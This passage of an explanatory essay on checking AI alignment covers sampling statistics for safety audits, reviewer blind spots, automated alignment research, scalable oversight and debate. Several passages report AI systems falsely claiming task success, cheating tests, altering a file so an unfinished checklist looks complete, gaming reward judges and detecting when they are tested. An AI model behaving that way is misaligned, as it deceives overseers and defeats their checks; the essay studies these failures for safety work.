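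The third assumption is that the system answers truthfully. A model that can tell a test from real use can answer the test as an aligned system would. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that, under stated assumptions, finite testing then can't establish whether the model is aligned. A short test used on every system also verifies nothing once its questions appear in training data.

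Developers can instead ask whether an AI rater performs as well as the people it would replace, which requires no theory of how it chooses. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) counts how many human raters the model beats. The test needs at least 30 items that people have rated. In most of its experiments, models that passed needed fewer than 100 items to do so, or between 100 and 150 under a stricter setting. On three datasets the model never passed, however many items the researchers used. The test is a sensible way to qualify a rater for routine work, but 100 items are unlikely to contain a mistake that happens once in 1,000 cases.

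### What 300 clean checks establish

Without assumptions that connect one answer to another, the hospital has to treat the assistant as a black box and rely on statistics. Suppose the assistant makes a harmful mistake in a share p of its messages. The chance that n randomly chosen messages contain no mistake is (1 − p)^n. With a 1% error rate and 300 messages, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If doctors check 300 messages and find nothing wrong, they can therefore reject an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. In general, the highest rate still compatible with a clean result is:

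1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026) applies it to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the exact version to plan human audits of a text detector.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, all of them clean |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
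| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

At two minutes a message, the last row would take a doctor about 1,000 hours.

The 95% means that the method would wrongly clear an assistant with a 1% error rate no more than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that also depends on how good such assistants usually are. An assistant with an error rate of 0.5% meets the 1% standard, but it would get through 300 checks without a mistake only 22% of the time. To allow one mistake and still support the 1% claim, the hospital would need about 475 checks.

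The number of messages to check has to be chosen in advance. If the doctors instead keep checking until they have seen 300 good messages in a row, an assistant with a 1% error rate will eventually pass, after about 1,900 checks on average, so passing wouldn't show that an assistant's error rate is below 1%.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, present a method that lets testers look at the results during testing. It bounds the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, because developers can fix or plan for the faults they already know about.

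The method works like a gambler repeatedly betting that the chance of a session showing something new is below some limit, such as 10%. She wins a little whenever a session shows nothing new and loses much more when one does. While the true chance is above the limit, the odds are against her, so she is unlikely ever to win much overall. If she does, that is good evidence that the chance has fallen below the limit. This holds over the whole series of bets, so testers can stop as soon as she has won enough.

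Li and colleagues tried this on records of coding-agent sessions, which contained 538 kinds of failure. Certifying that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. A hospital would want a much lower limit.

### When the checker misses mistakes

The rule of three assumes that doctors recognise every mistake they see. If they detect only a share s, a check turns up a mistake with probability s × p. A clean result limits that product to about 3/n, so the limit on the error rate itself is:

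p ≤ 3 / (s × n)

Vets have the same problem when they certify that animals are free of a disease. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* similarly builds the test's detection rate into the calculation. Absolute proof would require a perfect test of every animal, according to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*.

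Some detection rates from other kinds of checking show how much this matters:

| Share of mistakes detected | Comparable checkers | Limit after 300 clean checks | Clean checks needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1% | 30,000 |
| 70% | Radiologists in routine breast screening | 1.4% | 43,000 |
| 13.6% | Testers approving a coding agent's commands | 7.4% | 221,000 |
| 5% | The same testers after 50 or more requests | 20% | 600,000 |
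| 0% | Anyone who shares the mistaken belief | No limit | No number is enough |

A hospital can estimate s by planting messages with known mistakes, but the estimate is very uncertain if it plants only a few. If a doctor finds 14 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 49%. At that rate, 300 clean checks support a limit of about 2% instead of 1.4%. Confidence in the combined claim falls to about 90%, because each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong.

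The detection rate s also differs by kind of mistake. A doctor may spot nearly every wrong dose but almost no messages that are accurate but cruel. Adding a second doctor who is equally good at spotting a mistake and judges independently raises the detection rate from 70% to 91%, but adds nothing if both doctors share the mistaken belief. If reviewers never catch a kind of mistake, for whatever reason, extra cases don't help.

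For a general belief, the choice of checker can matter far more than the number of checks. Suppose the aligner believes that patients want their full prognosis at once, but three in ten don't. If the hospital asks ten patients like those who will get the message, and they can say what they want, there is a 97% chance that at least one will object. Doctors who share the aligner's belief might raise no objection in thirty thousand checks.

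AI judges can reduce human checking, but they don't remove this problem. Li and colleagues extended their method so that a cheap AI judge labels every session and a more reliable check covers a random part of them. This needed 896 reliable labels instead of 3,045 to reach the same 10% limit, but the agents had to run 8,943 sessions. The guarantee holds only if every real failure has some chance of getting the reliable check. It also depends on the reliable labels being correct, and in these experiments those labels came from another AI model.

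### Which cases to check

These limits apply only to the kind of cases the hospital sampled. If it wants to know how often the assistant will fail in use, it should draw cases at random from real use or something close to it.

In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with deliberately difficult prompts. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used AI graders to count misbehaviour. For behaviours whose frequency later changed by at least half, the simulated conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected because they had caused trouble before.

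The estimates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The estimate for one form of reward hacking was also too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of that 21-fold error on differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Three hundred checks without a failure in an unrealistic simulation may therefore be weak evidence about what would happen with real patients.

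A random sample can also miss the patients who matter most. If one message in 500 is about a terminal illness, there is a 55% chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of those messages. The hospital could then get a clean result without having checked any messages about dying patients. It could instead use stratified sampling, which means dividing the messages into groups and sampling each one. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, notes that this also gives a more precise overall estimate when cases within a group are similar and the groups differ.

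The hospital then needs about 300 clean checks for each group in which it wants to support a 1% limit. If it wants 95% confidence in ten such limits at once, it needs about 530 per group, because each limit is another chance to be wrong. But it can skip messages where the mistake can't occur. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) makes the same point about search systems, where an auditor looking for missed documents needs to check only the ones the system left out. If one message in 20 reports a serious result, the hospital can show that fewer than one in 1,000 of all messages break such news badly with 149 clean checks of messages that report serious results, instead of 2,995 clean checks across all messages.

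Deliberately difficult cases are better for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. The hospital might test the assistant with a patient who asks for her results but begs not to hear any numbers. If the assistant gives her the survival odds, that one case has exposed a fault that thousands of routine messages might have missed. A good response could also be strong evidence, if a bad assistant would probably have failed. Kaur illustrates this with an attack that makes an unsafe system misbehave 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. When the attack fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. An attack that works equally often on both kinds of system doesn't help tell them apart.

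Brown and colleagues can manage with six questions because each one separates values that the human would accept from values she wouldn't, and because their assumptions about the robot let them infer its behaviour everywhere else from its answers. Those assumptions aren't available for a language model, so the difficult cases used to test it have to cover many kinds of situation.

Fixed lists can miss faults concentrated in one place. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) simulated a model that was weak mainly in advanced chemistry. Audits with a fixed plan often passed it, and the paper warns that people may mistake such a pass for evidence that a system is robust. An adaptive audit uses earlier results to choose what to test next. If the assistant handled one grieving relative awkwardly, for example, the doctors would look at more cases involving grieving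 relatives.

Oversampling like this distorts the overall error rate, but auditors can correct for it if they know how much more often they picked each kind of case. Li and colleagues give less weight to the cases they oversampled. The hospital should still report each group's error rate separately. If the assistant harmed 2% of terminal patients and nobody else, its overall error rate would be one in 25,000, which would satisfy even the strictest standard in the first table of error rates.

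### When to test again

A clean result applies only to the system that was tested. If the aligner retrains the assistant, the old 300 checks no longer support a limit for the new version, even if the change was meant to affect only appointment reminders. The hospital can reuse the old questions to check whether anything has got worse, but only if the aligner hasn't trained on them.

The hospital should also keep testing when nobody has deliberately changed the model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often changed more while a model was in use than when a new one replaced it. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this, and the patients who write to the hospital can also change. A small daily sample would catch a large change quickly. If the error rate rose to 5%, doctors who checked 30 random messages a day and detected 70% of the mistakes in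 them would have about a two in three chance of finding one on the first day. But a rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 could go unnoticed for weeks.

The correct answers to a test can change when people's values do. A test in the style of Brown and colleagues stays valid through small shifts that don't change the best choices. But if patients who once preferred to hear bad news from a doctor come to prefer reading it at home first, an assistant that has kept up with them will fail the old test, and one that hasn't will pass. Running the same test more often wouldn't reveal this, so the hospital also has to ask new patients the questions from time to time.

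## What goes wrong when people judge reasoning they cannot follow?

All the calculations about clean checks assume that a reviewer can recognise a mistake. A doctor often can when checking a single message to a patient. But an automated aligner also does research, and it might send the hospital a long report concluding that frank messages are good for patients and that the new assistant is safe to use. A reviewer would then have to decide whether dozens of experiments measured the right things and whether together they support those conclusions.

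Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that such a report could be convincing and badly wrong even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone. The paper, which presents an argument rather than an experiment, considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents researches how to align the next. The research ends in an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the agent, and it helps to assess its successor. One wrong assessment could therefore put a misaligned agent to work on all the later ones.

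The plan could also fail because an agent sabotages the research or because nobody finds a way to align the next system, but Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. If researchers find no solution, they will know it, but an error they don't detect would leave them confident that they had succeeded.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues start from Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably say whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can fully specify what makes it a picture of a bus. Problems arise with hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is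 systematically flawed.

Random errors would be much less of a problem, because the hospital could add reviewers. If 51 people each have a 60% chance of judging a report correctly, and they judge independently, their majority verdict is right about 93% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 7% of the time. With such a bias, adding reviewers would make the wrong verdict look better supported.

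Researchers who want to make a model more capable can train it, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. But alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, deliberately misaligned models and signals from inside the network, and then judge what the results imply about the system they care about. Similarly, the hospital's aligner can count complaints and follow-up calls, but someone has to judge from these whether a message was good for the patient.

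Tasks that look crisp often contain fuzzy judgements. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a test environment and interpret what happens. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* makes the same point about programming, where a model decides what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to report. Most of these choices probably matter little, but a reviewer who wants to check only the important ones has to make another fuzzy judgement to identify them.

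Scientists have often judged badly and recovered. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that many nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Repeated testing corrects such errors, but less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, the decisive test of an overoptimistic assessment might be deploying a misaligned system. This worry applies mainly to systems that could do irreparable damage. Developers have released flawed chatbots and corrected them later, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch.

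### Why an AI's mistakes could be harder to find

Human researchers make mistakes too, so anyone arguing against automation has to show that an AI's mistakes would be worse or harder to spot. The most important reason to expect this is optimisation pressure. When developers train an AI on reviewers' approval, they reward it for removing errors that reviewers notice. This training doesn't penalise errors that reviewers miss, and it may even encourage those that make the results look stronger.

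Suppose an aligner writes 100 reports. Reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and never reject a correct report. The numbers are invented, but they show what can happen when training removes the obvious errors and adds a few subtle ones:

| | Before training on approval | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an obvious error | 10 | 0 |
| Reports with a subtle error | 10 | 15 |
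| Reports that reviewers reject | 11 | 3 |
| Wrong reports among those approved | 9 of 89 (10%) | 12 of 97 (12%) |

The aligner now makes fewer mistakes, and reviewers reject far fewer of its reports, but a larger share of the approved reports is wrong. Reviewers are as careful as before, but they now catch only 20% of the mistakes, down from 55%. A hospital that tested its reviewers last year by planting typical mistakes would now overestimate the share they catch.

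An AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model can work out that it is being tested. A reviewer might notice the file name. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the same information could leak in ways that a reviewer wouldn't check. If the hospital's aligner wrote all the messages from simulated patients, for example, the assistant might recognise the aligner's prose and behave differently with real patients.

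The amount of work adds to the problem. Anthropic's August project alone produced 1,601 methods, and a person who spent an hour on each would need about 40 working weeks. Reviewers under that pressure are likely to read faster and miss more. If agents begin to design the measures that other agents try to score well on, a flaw in one measure would also affect every study that used it. People invented the measure used in Anthropic's April project, performance gap recovered, and could at least examine it before the agents started.

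A correct solution for very advanced systems might depend on concepts that people don't have, or on rules of thumb that an AI learned from more data than anyone could read. A reviewer who can't follow the argument for such a solution can't tell a gap in it from a valid step that she doesn't understand.

### What training on approval has done so far

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched a video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

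Lang and Forré also describe two demonstrations from 2024 that used artificial evaluators in place of people. In one, an agent was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The evaluator couldn't tell which one the agent had reached, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In the other, a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge, so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete.

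The closest evidence about human reviewers comes from a 2024 study by Wen and others of people who lacked the time or skill to evaluate answers properly. According to Lang and Forré, models misled these people into overestimating the models' performance on question answering and programming. This supports the claim about optimisation pressure, since a hospital reviewer with a long report and a full clinic also lacks time and may lack expertise. The study doesn't show how often experts with enough time would be misled, or how often this would happen with today's models.

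Newer models do falsely claim success. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing a task in 29% of samples. These rates come from unusually hard conditions, and the developers caught the behaviour because they could check the result. The rates are therefore stronger evidence that models will claim success after failing, and weaker evidence that reviewers will believe them.

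A commenter on Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) asks what an AI can learn from reviewers' approval when the reviewers are mistaken. The commenter imagines Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, training an AI only on its own material and its reviewers' verdicts. These reviewers always give prizes to essays that find AI less risky than the organisation already thinks. The commenter asks how those verdicts could produce an AI that tells the organisation it isn't worried enough. The commenter grants that training can turn an ability to verify solutions into an ability to produce them. But these reviewers can't verify the answer, so the training would teach the AI what they like to hear.

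The hospital could make the same mistake. If all its reviewers thought frankness was a doctor's first duty, they would approve the reports that put frankness first, and the aligner would learn to write more reports like those.

### Ten studies that agree

An assessment can also be wrong when each study in it is sound. Suppose a developer thinks that an assistant is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the odds are 1 to 1. Ten studies then find in its favour, and each result is twice as likely if the assistant is safe as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds:

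odds after ten studies = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

probability of safety = 1,024 ÷ 1,025 ≈ 99.9%

But suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption that determines their results. If the first study finds in the assistant's favour, the other nine will too, so they add no evidence. The odds are still 2 to 1, and the probability that the assistant is safe is 67%. The developer who multiplied ten times puts the chance that it is unsafe at about one in a thousand, when it is actually one in three.

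There are cases in between, where the studies fall into groups and only the groups are independent:

| Independent groups among the ten studies | Odds of safety | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Another way to model a shared assumption is to suppose that the studies are informative if it's true and worthless if it's false. If the developer is 90% sure of the assumption, and the results don't change that, ten studies give:

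0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 94.9%

A thousand more studies of the same kind couldn't raise this above 95%. The developer would learn more from one good test of the assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten papers that all assume the "persona selection model", the theory that a language model acts as one of many characters it learned from text. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong too. In the hospital, ten studies covering different diseases, wordings and age groups might find that patients are glad to get frank messages. If every study asked patients on the day they read the message, all ten would miss distress that began a week later. A reviewer could read each study carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

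Some shared assumptions are easy to see, for example when two papers use the same technique. Others come from the researchers, whether AI or human. Copies of one AI model share their training data and any bias in the reward model that trained them, and human reviewers share biases of their own. Checking studies in pairs can miss dependencies among three or more. If someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match, any two of the three results are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Dependencies can also appear later, when a more capable model learns to do something that a whole group of studies had assumed was impossible.

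A reviewer could avoid some of this by relying on a few key studies, but if an agent picks them out of thousands, she has to trust its choice. Safety engineers have proposed drawing a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which claims depend on which others. This would force an aligner to state the assumptions it knows about, but the diagram would still leave out any that nobody has noticed.

### Working out what the reviewer thought she saw

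If reviewers misjudge what the AI did and give the wrong feedback, a developer might correct for the mistake. In the robot experiment, suppose the developer knows that a rater thought the hand was holding the ball. The rater's approval then shows that she wants the robot to grasp the ball, so the developer can reward grasping from then on. Lang and Forré turn this idea into a theory.

They assume that a person judges behaviour by its features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. Her feedback depends on the features she believes are present, but what the behaviour is really worth to her depends on the features it has:

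her score = sum over features of (how strongly she believes the feature is present × how much she values it)

real value to her = sum over features of (how strongly the feature is present × how much she values it)

An earlier version of the theory treated her belief as a set of probabilities, one for each complete sequence of events that might have happened. Lang and Forré consider it more realistic to assume that people think in features.

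In one of their examples, a reviewer overlooks a security hole in a program. Suppose, using invented numbers, that working code is worth 5 to her and a security hole is worth −20. She gives the program a score of 5, although its real value to her is −15. Ordinary RLHF would learn that code like this is good. A developer who knows that she missed the hole can instead conclude only that she values working code at 5. Her feedback so far doesn't show what she thinks of security holes, and it would be the same if she liked them.

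Now she reviews another working program and does notice its hole. She scores it at −15. Since working code is worth 5, the hole must be worth −20. The developer can then correct the first program's value to −15, even though she praised it, without asking her to review it again.

The calculation depends on knowing what she noticed. If the developer had only the first program and wrongly assumed she had seen the hole, he would conclude that security holes don't bother her at all. In the hospital, a doctor might approve a frank message because she thinks the patient's daughter is with the patient. Her approval would support frankness with patients who have company. An aligner that missed this would send the same message to patients who are alone.

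Lang and Forré prove that a developer who has a person's scores and knows what that person believes can recover what she values, up to an ambiguity that they describe exactly. The ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur can be built by adding and subtracting the combinations she believes she sees. In practice, she doesn't have to understand every case, but she must sometimes notice each kind of harm, because a harm that nobody ever recognises doesn't affect the feedback.

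Nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to supply them. One model would read everything and represent what is there, while another would represent only what the human evaluator notices. Developers might get the second by telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version that might miss similar things. They would train a simple scoring rule on the second model's internal representation to predict people's ratings, then apply the same rule to the first model's representation.

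They call the imitation of human beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, and they haven't tested it. There is already some reason to doubt that it would work, because Peng and colleagues' digital twins were better informed and more rational than the people they represented. A simulated reviewer with that fault would notice holes that the real reviewer misses, and the developer would misread the real reviewer's approval in the way just described.

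The theory also assumes that the person's values are right and only her beliefs about the AI's behaviour are wrong. It could correct a doctor's approval of a message she misread, but if she read the message correctly and was wrong to value frankness over comfort, it would reproduce her mistake.

### The case for going ahead

Leike's original case for automation was that checking an idea is often easier than having it, and that people have to judge human researchers' proposals anyway. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), adds that building an AI researcher as good as the best human experts should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence on their own, they could also build the AI researcher and then use its help.

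But Carlsmith also argues that when researchers evaluate a colleague's paper, they usually have good evidence that she was trying to get it right. They have much less evidence of this for an AI, so they have to rely more on the paper itself.

Carlsmith suggests evaluating the process as well as the output. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still have good reasons to trust it if she knows how its authors work. People could gather similar evidence about an AI by studying how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, and by examining its internal workings. Developers might also train a model to imitate a trusted researcher so closely that they could rely on it wherever they would rely on him. Carlsmith leaves open whether this would work.

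Bowkis and colleagues accept that good performance might carry over from one task to another, but ask how anyone would know that it had. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent could become excellent at predicting their results and still design bad experiments. Someone would have to judge the experiments to find out, which was the original difficulty. The alternative is to predict the outcome from an understanding of how AI systems generalise, but researchers don't yet understand this well enough.

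Carlsmith thinks the difficulty varies a lot within alignment research. Some of it aims to improve a number. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which researchers have to interpret their results but can test their interpretations by checking what they predict. He is fairly optimistic about automating both, partly because companies that want AI to do biology or improve its own capabilities will have to solve the same evaluation problems. He worries more about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples are philosophy, futurism and political debate, and he considers the human record in them weak. He would therefore automate empirical research first and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

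This is a good plan for much of the work, but it leaves two of the problems in this section unsolved. Carlsmith himself says that a safety case, the argument that a system is safe to use, is partly a conceptual project because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to do the most damage at that step. Questions about human interests are also partly conceptual. The hospital can measure whether patients who read their prognosis make better use of their remaining months, but not how much a week of fear counts against that.

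Leike would put less weight on these limits at first. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that developers only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. People can still read such a model's work, and he says his team spends very little time on judgements of research taste. If models turn out to have poor taste, they could try a great many ideas, let researchers filter the findings, and replicate the most interesting results many times.

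Repeating studies protects against luck, but not against a shared assumption. If ten studies all asked patients too early, repeating each one ten times would give a hundred studies with the same fault. A human-level automated researcher would also still be under pressure to please its reviewers, even if they could read its work, because that pressure comes from its training and not from superior intelligence. Leike expects that once people no longer understand what their models do, the work will feel like improving a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. His team doesn't know why it has made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, but its best guess is that the tasks it has correct answers for don't benefit from reasoning.

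Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest testing agents on research questions that people answered only after the agents' training data ends, so that reviewers can compare the agents' answers with known results. If reviewers found nearly all the hidden errors, including those that several papers shared, that would be strong evidence for Leike's view.

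### Does the hospital need proof?

Another reply is that proof of alignment is the wrong standard, since people often delegate decisions without it. They use financial advisers who charge more than clients would like, and doctors who give cases less thought than patients would like. On this view, the hospital should ask when it would do better by delegating a decision to the aligner than by deciding itself.

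In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) formally model when a person should delegate a decision to an AI. The answer depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and what they call its reach, meaning the options and situations open to it. The person is uncertain about all three and compares the results she expects from delegating with those she expects from deciding alone.

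Delegating every possible decision turns out to require a great deal. Even if the AI shares her values, she must trust its expectations completely:

E[X | the AI expects X to be at least t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

If she learns that the AI expects at least 50 patients in 100 to benefit, she must come to expect at least 50 herself, and the same must hold for anything else it might estimate. If their values may differ, she must also agree with its preferences once she knows its beliefs and values, so whenever she would then prefer one action to another, the AI must prefer it too. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as near-perfect alignment.

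Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her adviser will say either 60% or 40%. She believes it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%, so she thinks he is far too cautious.

She should let him decide whether to buy, whatever the price. At a price of 0.55, she wouldn't buy on her own, so she would gain nothing. Half the time, the adviser thinks rain is 60% likely and buys, and she then gains 0.45, so delegating is worth 0.225 to her. He still makes some choices she would disagree with. For example, at a price of 0.90 he never buys, although she would want the ticket if she knew he had said 60%. But she wouldn't have bought it on her own either, so delegating costs her nothing.

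A capable AI's wider reach can make results better or worse. It may find good options that a person would never have had, which can make it worth using even if its values are somewhat off. It may also get into worse situations than a person would, or be able to use sophisticated manipulation. A doctor at the hospital might break bad news to a few patients a day and would notice if a conversation went badly. An assistant could do it for hundreds of patients at once, so the hospital can't judge it only by how well it would handle one doctor's patients.

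Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides always choose whatever has the highest expected value. They accept that this is rarely true of people or neural networks, but argue that the theory is still useful, because if unlimited delegation is this hard to justify with a perfectly rational AI whose reasoning is visible, it will be harder with an opaque one.

Asking whether to delegate a particular task is more useful to the hospital than asking whether the aligner is aligned in general, because the hospital can approve some tasks and refuse others. The answer still depends on how accurate the hospital believes the aligner is at that task. Staff can check appointment reminders by counting how many patients turn up, but for messages about dying, most of the hospital's evidence might be the aligner's own long report.

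## Can AI assistance make such reasoning checkable?

A reviewer who can't judge the aligner's report as a whole might still be able to judge one page of it, or decide between two AI systems that disagree about it. Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Its methods are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

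### Judging one part at a time

In iterated amplification, which Christiano and two colleagues proposed in 2018, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI assistant answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the assistant to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it more useful for harder questions.

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether frank messages are good for patients. A reviewer might ask separately whether patients understood the figures, how they felt a week later and whether they called the clinic. For each question, she sees a small amount of evidence and decides what it implies. She doesn't have to follow the whole report, but she has to assume that right answers to her questions will together give a right answer to the original question. If she doesn't think to ask whether patients were alone when they read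 the message, she won't learn this from the other answers.

In recursive reward modelling, people instead train an AI on the simpler job of helping a reviewer with an evaluation, then use its help to evaluate a more capable system. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) gives the example of judging a summary of a book that the reviewer hasn't read. A model summarises each chapter, and she checks the book summary against the chapter summaries. She has to assume that they include everything that could have changed her verdict. OpenAI warned that this kind of help could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

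Neither method copes well with values that change over time, according to Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*. In amplification, people have to do the splitting, which gets harder as tasks become more complex. Recursive reward modelling, as they describe it, leaves people out after the first round, so nobody would correct the later systems if people came to want something else. Mai and colleagues propose this procedure instead:

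1. Developers regularly retrain an AI of roughly human ability on tasks that people can judge, so that it keeps up with their current values.
2. A more capable AI, the planner, splits a hard task into subtasks. The human-level AI solves each subtask and rates the solution.
3. The planner combines the solutions, and an automatic checker tests whether the result is correct.
4. Training rewards the planner for a correct result and for good ratings on the parts.

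This procedure does not assess whether the complete solution is good for people. Mai and colleagues instead rely on what they call part-to-complete generalization, the hypothesis that if the parts are aligned with human values, the whole will be too.

Their own example shows how the hypothesis could fail. An AI has to book a restaurant for a group using three harmless subtasks: asking someone where they like to eat, finding a restaurant that suits everyone, and booking a table. A good planner asks everyone, finds a restaurant they all like and books it. A bad one books a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and only then looks for one they all like, but someone rating the subtasks separately would see nothing wrong.

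Mai and colleagues haven't tested the hypothesis, but they expect it to hold to some extent because the planner may learn the intention behind the ratings. They also suggest three measures, which are untested too: limiting how the planner can combine solutions, making subtasks about as hard as a person can handle so that less depends on the combination, and having the human-level AI judge a summary of the whole.

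The hospital has good reason to doubt the hypothesis. One subtask might be to state the diagnosis accurately, another to explain the survival odds in plain numbers, and a third to give a counsellor's phone number. A doctor would approve all three, but together they could make a cruel message for a woman alone at eleven at night. There is also no automatic way to check whether the message is correct.

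When human values change, retraining the human-level AI helps only if some subtask depends on the value that changed. If patients came to prefer reading bad news at home, the retrained AI would have learned this, but a planner trained earlier might never assign it the subtask of deciding where patients should get the news.

### Asking another AI to find the faults

Another option is to have a second AI criticise the aligner's work. The reviewer sees the work with a list of alleged faults and decides which are real. This assumes that the critic finds the faults that matter and that the reviewer can recognise a real fault when shown one. In OpenAI's experiments with summaries, a model's critical comments helped people find 50% more flaws on average. The comments also helped people find flaws in summaries that had been deliberately written to be plausible but wrong.

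In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI judges to examine when criticism helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with letting the proposer defend its answer unopposed. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally. In the other two, it made no difference.

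The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges did much less checking when a critic was involved and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. One critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

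A hospital could test for both conditions by planting known faults in reports. A critic might well be better than a doctor at noticing that a survey left out patients who never replied, but it is less likely to be better at noticing that a message is unkind, especially if the critic shares the aligner's belief in frankness.

A critic can also reduce the pressure on an AI to please its reviewers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, using a weaker AI's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to fool the judge. With a critic that received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when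 the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between no critic and direct reward.

But the critic learned to fool the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They think training will probably produce this behaviour unless developers restrict the players. They could detect it because the maths problems had known answers. A hospital training a critic to review messages to dying patients would find it much harder to tell whether the critic was finding real faults or fooling the judge.

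### Two AIs argue and a person decides

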